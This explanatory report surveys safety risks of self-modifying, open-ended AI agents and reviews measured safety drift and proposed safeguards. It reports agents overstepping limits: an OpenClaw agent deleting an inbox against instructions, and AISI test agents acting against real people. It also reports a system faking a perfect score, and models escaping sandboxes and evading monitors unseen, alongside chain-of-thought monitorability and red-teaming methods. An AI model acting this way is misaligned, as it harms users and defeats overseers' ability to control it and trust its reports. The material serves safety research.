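Edward Hughes, the lead author, now faces this choice in practice. He is chief scientist of Inherent, a London company that builds AI for scientific discovery, according to Foresight Institute's *Ed Hughes*. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) reports that the company raised $50 million in May 2026 and is a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider its effects on society as well as its profits. One of its investors predicts in Index Ventures' *Inherent* that science done this way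 will be "messier, less legible, but capable of exceptional outcomes".

That is an investor's description, but it fits badly with the 2024 requirement that people keep learning from the system. Tantum Collins, the chief executive, takes a position in between. In an interview summarised by another investor, Radical Ventures, he accepts that some results may be unintelligible at first and bets that better interfaces between people and AI will make them clear. If they don't, the company will have to choose between useful results and results people can understand.

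### Raising AI like children

Hughes offered a more hopeful argument in a 2025 talk. Human societies already contain open-ended learners, namely children. Each generation learns from the last, goes beyond it in some respects and does things its parents never imagined. People aren't generally afraid of this, because education, institutions and norms shape children. Air Street Press's written summary of the talk, *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), concludes that by this logic, open-ended AI embedded in human culture might be safer than brittle tools isolated in laboratories.

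The argument's greatest strength is that it doesn't require predicting how a system will turn out. Parents can't guarantee that a newborn will never become dangerous. Societies instead watch people as they develop, trust them gradually and correct them when they go wrong, which is what an updating observer does. Inherent plans to treat its AI systems similarly, giving them responsibilities that people regularly review and adjust as the systems earn trust.

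Culture can also turn out badly, and according to the summary, embedding AI in it would require visibility, control and aligned incentives, none of which is guaranteed today. In one experiment that Hughes described from his own field, for example, language models played a game about giving to others while their strategies evolved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed a cooperative culture, while GPT-4o became risk-averse. The culture that AI agents develop may therefore depend heavily on which model they use.

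Children are also a reassuring comparison for reasons that may not apply to AI. They take about two decades to grow up, no single child becomes more capable than everyone else together, and all of them need other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds the strongest reply on this last point, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they couldn't run without human participation. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has much more reason to keep them educated and reasonably content than one that depends on taxes from AI companies. Even the worst regimes in history needed people to run them and risked collapse if they failed to meet basic needs.

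If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the safety that Hughes credits to norms and institutions came partly from mutual dependence. AI could remove that dependence without breaking any norms. This could happen even if no AI system rebelled, because firms and governments could replace people one task at a time, for sensible reasons each time.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the point to culture. When customs and beliefs ruin the community that holds them, they tend to disappear with it. Sahoo calls this a "weak but real guardrail". AI can weaken it by producing stories and ideas, choosing which ones people see, and replacing people as conversation partners. A harmful idea could then spread between AI systems without depending on healthy people to carry it.

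The change might also be hard to notice. People know when they lose their jobs, but culture shapes what people want, so a society whose values had drifted might feel no loss. Sheth and colleagues also warn that repeated exposure to an AI's artifacts could shift human values toward the AI's, when human culture was supposed to shape the AI.

The evidence for this is still thin. Sahoo's main example is Sydney, a moody and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News reports and social media posts about Sydney were likely to end up in training data, and researchers later found they could easily prompt models from other companies to behave like it. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI to another through published text. But people wrote many of those reports and researchers asked for the imitation, so the example doesn't show that such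 patterns spread without human help.

Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe a danger that would grow as AI replaces people. AI companies still need customers, staff and permission to build data centres. Hughes's argument is most convincing while AI depends on people in these ways and they have time to correct it. The superhuman systems that his 2024 paper was about would need people least and give them the least time, so his argument is least convincing for those systems.

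## Measured safety drift and proposed safeguards, 2025 to 2026

Most of the dangers in this debate are forecasts, but since 2025 researchers have also let agents modify themselves and measured whether they became less safe. The broadest of these studies, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), defines "misevolution" as unintended, harmful change that comes from an agent's own self-improvement. It tests for misevolution in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows in a task).

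The studies in this section mainly report two measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it carries out. The two don't have to add up to 100 per cent, because an agent may try to comply and fail.

### Four routes to a less safe agent

An agent can retrain its own model. In a method called Absolute Zero, one language model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from the results of running the code. Shao and colleagues gave 400 harmful requests to four models trained this way. The share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. In the two models that specialised in code, the share of requests for malicious software that they refused also fell, from 31.3 to 0.6 per cent in one and from 32.5 to 5 per cent in the other. The problems they had trained on contained nothing explicitly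 harmful. However, at least two of the four started as base models, which haven't had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse, so these models may have lost some incidental caution rather than a trained safeguard.

A fifth model, which operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, practised on tasks it had chosen to match its weaknesses. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Before the training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied. It became much worse at avoiding phishing websites but better in one category of test, which involved the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

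Memory can change an agent's behaviour without retraining. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With these notes, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

In a second memory test, the researchers wrote records of past conversations and their ratings, then gave agents a new request. One medical agent had records in which reassurance earned good ratings. When a user said they had been shot, it reassured them and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took such shortcuts in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none did so without the records. The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's behaviour was stable until about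 round 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to please customers.

These memory tests depend on misleading feedback. In one simulated sale, the researchers told the customer to give a high score only if the salesperson lied about what a drone could do. The results therefore show what happens when an agent trusts bad feedback, but not how often real customers would give it.

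For the third route, agents made a tool during a harmless task and could reuse it in a riskier one. For example, an agent might write a program that shares event posters through a public link, then use it to send a confidential financial report to the board. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. Agents also had to turn software projects from the internet into tools, and the researchers had hidden malicious code in 371 versions of them. The best of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of these versions. But the instructions told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference, which made the malicious lines easy to miss.

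For the fourth route, a search program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and then chose one. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6 per cent of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3 per cent. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

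### How much of the damage simple repairs undid

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each route. They gave the model a short round of safety training. For the other routes, they only added instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

| Route and measure | Before self-modification | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe answers, smaller base model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
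| Memory: refusals of malicious code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools: refusals of projects with hidden malicious code, Qwen3-235B | not tested | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals in the memory and workflow tests. They helped much more with hidden malicious code, probably because the original instructions had directed attention away from it.

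Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent check. In customer service, ten of the models behaved unsafely in 90 to 100 per cent of cases with the misleading memories, and almost never without them. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested. Each field had only about ten cases, so a difference of ten percentage points may reflect a single response. In sales, the other ten models were already unsafe in 40 to 80 per cent of cases without memories, so self-modification explains only part of their final scores.

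The newer models behaved unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases when they reused their own tools, down from 56 to 76 per cent for the models in the earlier study. They still accepted between 82 and 95 per cent of the projects with hidden malicious code. With a security reminder, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted about 3 per cent, but ByteDance's Doubao still accepted 83 per cent. Reminders about memory also had uneven effects. One ended GPT-5.2's unsafe behaviour in sales but left it at 100 per cent in service, and two other models got worse in sales. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works for one model or task will work for another.

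### A replication and a contrary result

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), avoided the problem of misleading feedback by having agents learn only from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households. They then gave the agents harmful tasks. Attack success rose for all seven models in all three sets of tests, even though the models' weights never changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 17 to 23 per cent when its memory came from a fixed set of earlier tasks.

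Long prompts can also make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success on browser tasks for agents that kept adding to their memories:

| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
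| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the memories caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because records of successful work show an agent how to proceed but seldom when to stop. Retrieving more records made the agents less safe, even though each record was harmless. When the researchers added records of refusals, the success rate of attacks rose much less, but the agents failed at harmless tasks more often.

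Self-modification can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model run commands and use apps on a person's computer. Their OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file containing their core instructions during that time. The researchers gave four models a file that one agent had rewritten, and tested each on 30 web pages containing hidden or manipulative instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, though for two of them the difference was a single attack. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

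This is probably because people on Moltbook, or their agents, talked a lot about security. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 were about safety awareness. What an agent reads and remembers seems to make its behaviour safer or less safe, so developers need to know what an agent's experience contains as well as how much of it there is.

### How close these agents are to open-endedness

None of these studies tested whether an observer kept finding the agents' artifacts novel and learnable, so they don't show that any agent met the 2024 definition. Most agents were probably far from it, because their tasks came from fixed collections and the experiments lasted from three rounds to a little over 800 steps. Absolute Zero comes closest because it generates its own problems, but these are all short coding exercises of three kinds. Sheth and colleagues place agents with growing memories on a continuum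 between fixed models and fully open-ended systems, which they say aren't yet in wide use.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that drift can occur without open-endedness. In one of their two settings, the agent was still less safe after they froze its memory before testing, which stopped it from producing or learning anything new. The measurements are therefore evidence about the reuse of past experience. An open-ended system that reused its experience for years might drift further, but a few hundred steps are too few to show how far.

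These results do support the argument against certifying such systems only once. The customer-service agent had changed by round 60, so a regulator's approval at round 50 would have applied to an earlier version.

### An inbox that the agent began to delete

Sheth and colleagues also cite incidents with OpenClaw outside the laboratory. The best documented involved Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had tried an agent on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to a real one, with instructions to ask before acting. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox and that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

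According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to ask first during context compaction, when an agent shortens its working notes to make room for more. Open-ended search did not cause this failure, but the failure is relevant to self-modifying agents because the safeguard was a sentence in notes that the agent was rewriting. A program outside the agent that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would not have depended on the agent's memory.

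### Sandboxes

A sandbox like the Darwin Gödel Machine's is attractive for open-ended systems because the designer only has to decide which connections to close, without having to predict what the system will invent.

The weak point of isolating agents is that useful work often requires an internet connection. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access to make a test of their hacking skills realistic. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If specialists in dangerous AI can misjudge how much access is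 safe, less experienced developers probably will too. An agent that designs medicines or runs a business would also need more access than one taking a test.

### Staying near known safe behaviour

Another proposal is to let a system explore only close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. If *S* is the set of safe behaviours and *d* measures how different two behaviours are, a new behaviour *x* is allowed only if

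*d*(*x*, *s*) ≤ ε for at least one *s* in *S*

where ε is the largest permitted difference. The nearest experimental support is still the safe version of MAP-Elites that roboticists tried on simulated pendulums.

If ε is 1 and every behaviour that passes joins *S*, then after 100 steps the system may be 100 units from anything people originally checked, even though every step followed the rule. If *S* never grows, the system stays in the same region and will probably run out of new things to find. The developer can avoid both problems by having people check each addition to *S*, but then *S* can grow no faster than people can check.

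The choice of *d* also matters, because two programs may differ by only one character even though one saves a file and the other deletes it. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate novelty and risk where no formula exists, but the safeguard would then be only as good as the model's judgement.

### Budgets on complexity

A complexity budget limits how much more complicated each new artifact may be than the last, or how quickly a system may change. It should give reviewers time to understand one change before the next arrives. Sheth and colleagues propose such budgets but do not test them.

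The misevolution experiments give some reason for doubt, because they show that small changes can do a lot of damage. The workflow that lost most of its refusals had only gained two extra attempts and a step to choose between them, and a single rewarded refund changed the customer-service agent's behavior. A permanent limit on complexity would also violate one of the four conditions that Soros and Stanley consider necessary for open-ended evolution. A limit on speed alone would avoid that conflict, and it would help most when an artifact is dangerous because nobody has had time to understand it.

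As a related precaution, Shao and colleagues recommend that developers log every self-modification, run safety tests before it takes effect, and keep earlier versions so they can restore one that passed. They didn't test this either. Restoring an earlier version is easy when the agent is only a collection of files, but it doesn't recover emails that the agent has since deleted.

### Human selection

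People can also decide which artifacts a system keeps and builds on, as Picbreeder's visitors and the breeders of tame foxes did.

Human review works best when a person can judge an artifact by looking at it. A picture takes a second to judge, but a long program may take a day. The problem is harder in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where every memory was harmless by itself. A reviewer who approved the memories one at a time would have had no reason to reject any, and the agent would still have become less safe. Reviewers would have to test the whole agent after each batch of changes, as well as read the changes.

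### Overseers that adapt

Since people can't inspect everything, Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which cheap automatic monitors would check every artifact and pass suspicious ones to better and more expensive reviewers, with people at the top. The overseers would keep learning, and might themselves be open-ended, so that they could recognise dangers that didn't exist when they started.

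The hierarchy reduces the number of artifacts people have to examine. If a hypothetical system produces 10,000 artifacts a day and the first monitor flags 1 per cent, people have 100 to examine. But if ten of the 10,000 are dangerous and the monitor catches nine in ten, one dangerous artifact a day gets through unexamined. An adaptive monitor has to stay that accurate as the artifacts change.

None of the misevolution studies tested an overseer that adapted along with the agent. Such an overseer could also drift, especially if it learned from the verdicts of the system it was supposed to check. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fake perfect score shows why the overseer also needs evidence that the agent can't edit. That evidence may be hard to collect. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six kinds of places, including log files, program code and their core instructions,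 so a monitor that watched only the memory file would miss much of it.

### Readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. People or another model can read it and may find signs of a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by a large group of safety researchers, called this a promising but fragile opportunity. It acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and asked developers to consider how their training choices affect whether reasoning stays readable. This kind of monitoring is attractive for an open-ended system because nobody would have to guess what the system might invent if it explained each plan in plain language.

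AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by AISI on 2 December, concludes from AISI's tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

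The Chinese news site ifeng Tech reports in *AI has learned "mental arithmetic" and can evade monitoring?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also plan more without leaving a trace, though the test doesn't show that it does. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

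In a third test, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Another recent model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of trials in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

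ifeng Tech reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. This matters more for agents that rewrite themselves than for fixed ones. A search that keeps whatever scores highest has no reason to preserve readable reasoning unless readability is part of the score, and once it is, the search may find reasoning that reads well and leaves out what matters.

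### Diversity search as a safety tool

Rainbow Teaming, introduced by Samvelyan and colleagues in 2024, searches for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. Clune gives it as an example of an open-ended method that makes AI safer. It uses a grid like that of MAP-Elites, in which a cell might combine a type of harm with a style of persuasion, such as fraud requested through role play. One language model varies the prompts already in the grid, and another judges whether a new prompt gets a more harmful answer than the one in its cell. The grid makes the search look for different tricks, whereas a search for the single most effective prompt could produce hundreds of versions of the same one. Developers can then train the targeted model to resist the prompts found.

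Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit and want to extend it from fixed models to whole open-ended systems, with testers setting up rare or hostile conditions as a system evolves. That would be harder, because a list of weaknesses may no longer apply once an agent has rewritten itself. Testers would also need to check for slow changes in behaviour, which they can't detect with a single prompt.

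Lehman and colleagues argued more broadly in *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning usually prepares a system for situations that resemble its training, but the real world also produces events to which nobody could have assigned a probability. Life has survived such events without any prediction because evolution produces many different forms. Some of them survive each new shock, and their descendants diversify again. On this view, open-ended processes could prepare AI for the unforeseen better than training on a fixed set of problems.

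This is a good reason to value variety, but it describes how some lineages survive while many others die out. A hospital, however, needs the particular system it uses to be safe. Robustness can also harm people, as when bacteria survive an antibiotic they have never encountered. Sheth and colleagues reply more simply that the mechanisms that help a system adapt can also take it beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

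### Proposed rules

Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Two proposals from American public debate in 2026 would affect such systems, though neither mentions open-endedness.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined one safeguard in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Under a wider law on advanced AI, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The wait would give people time to test a model before its mistakes could influence its successor. It would do little about drift between releases, such as that of the customer-service agent, which changed after about 60 conversations while its model stayed the same. It probably wouldn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine either, which improved the code around an existing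 model.

In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, which has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar had made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban could apply directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, depending on how it defines recursive self-improvement, a term companies already disagree about. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would cover programming help that developers use every day. If the ban applied only when no person takes part, a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each step.
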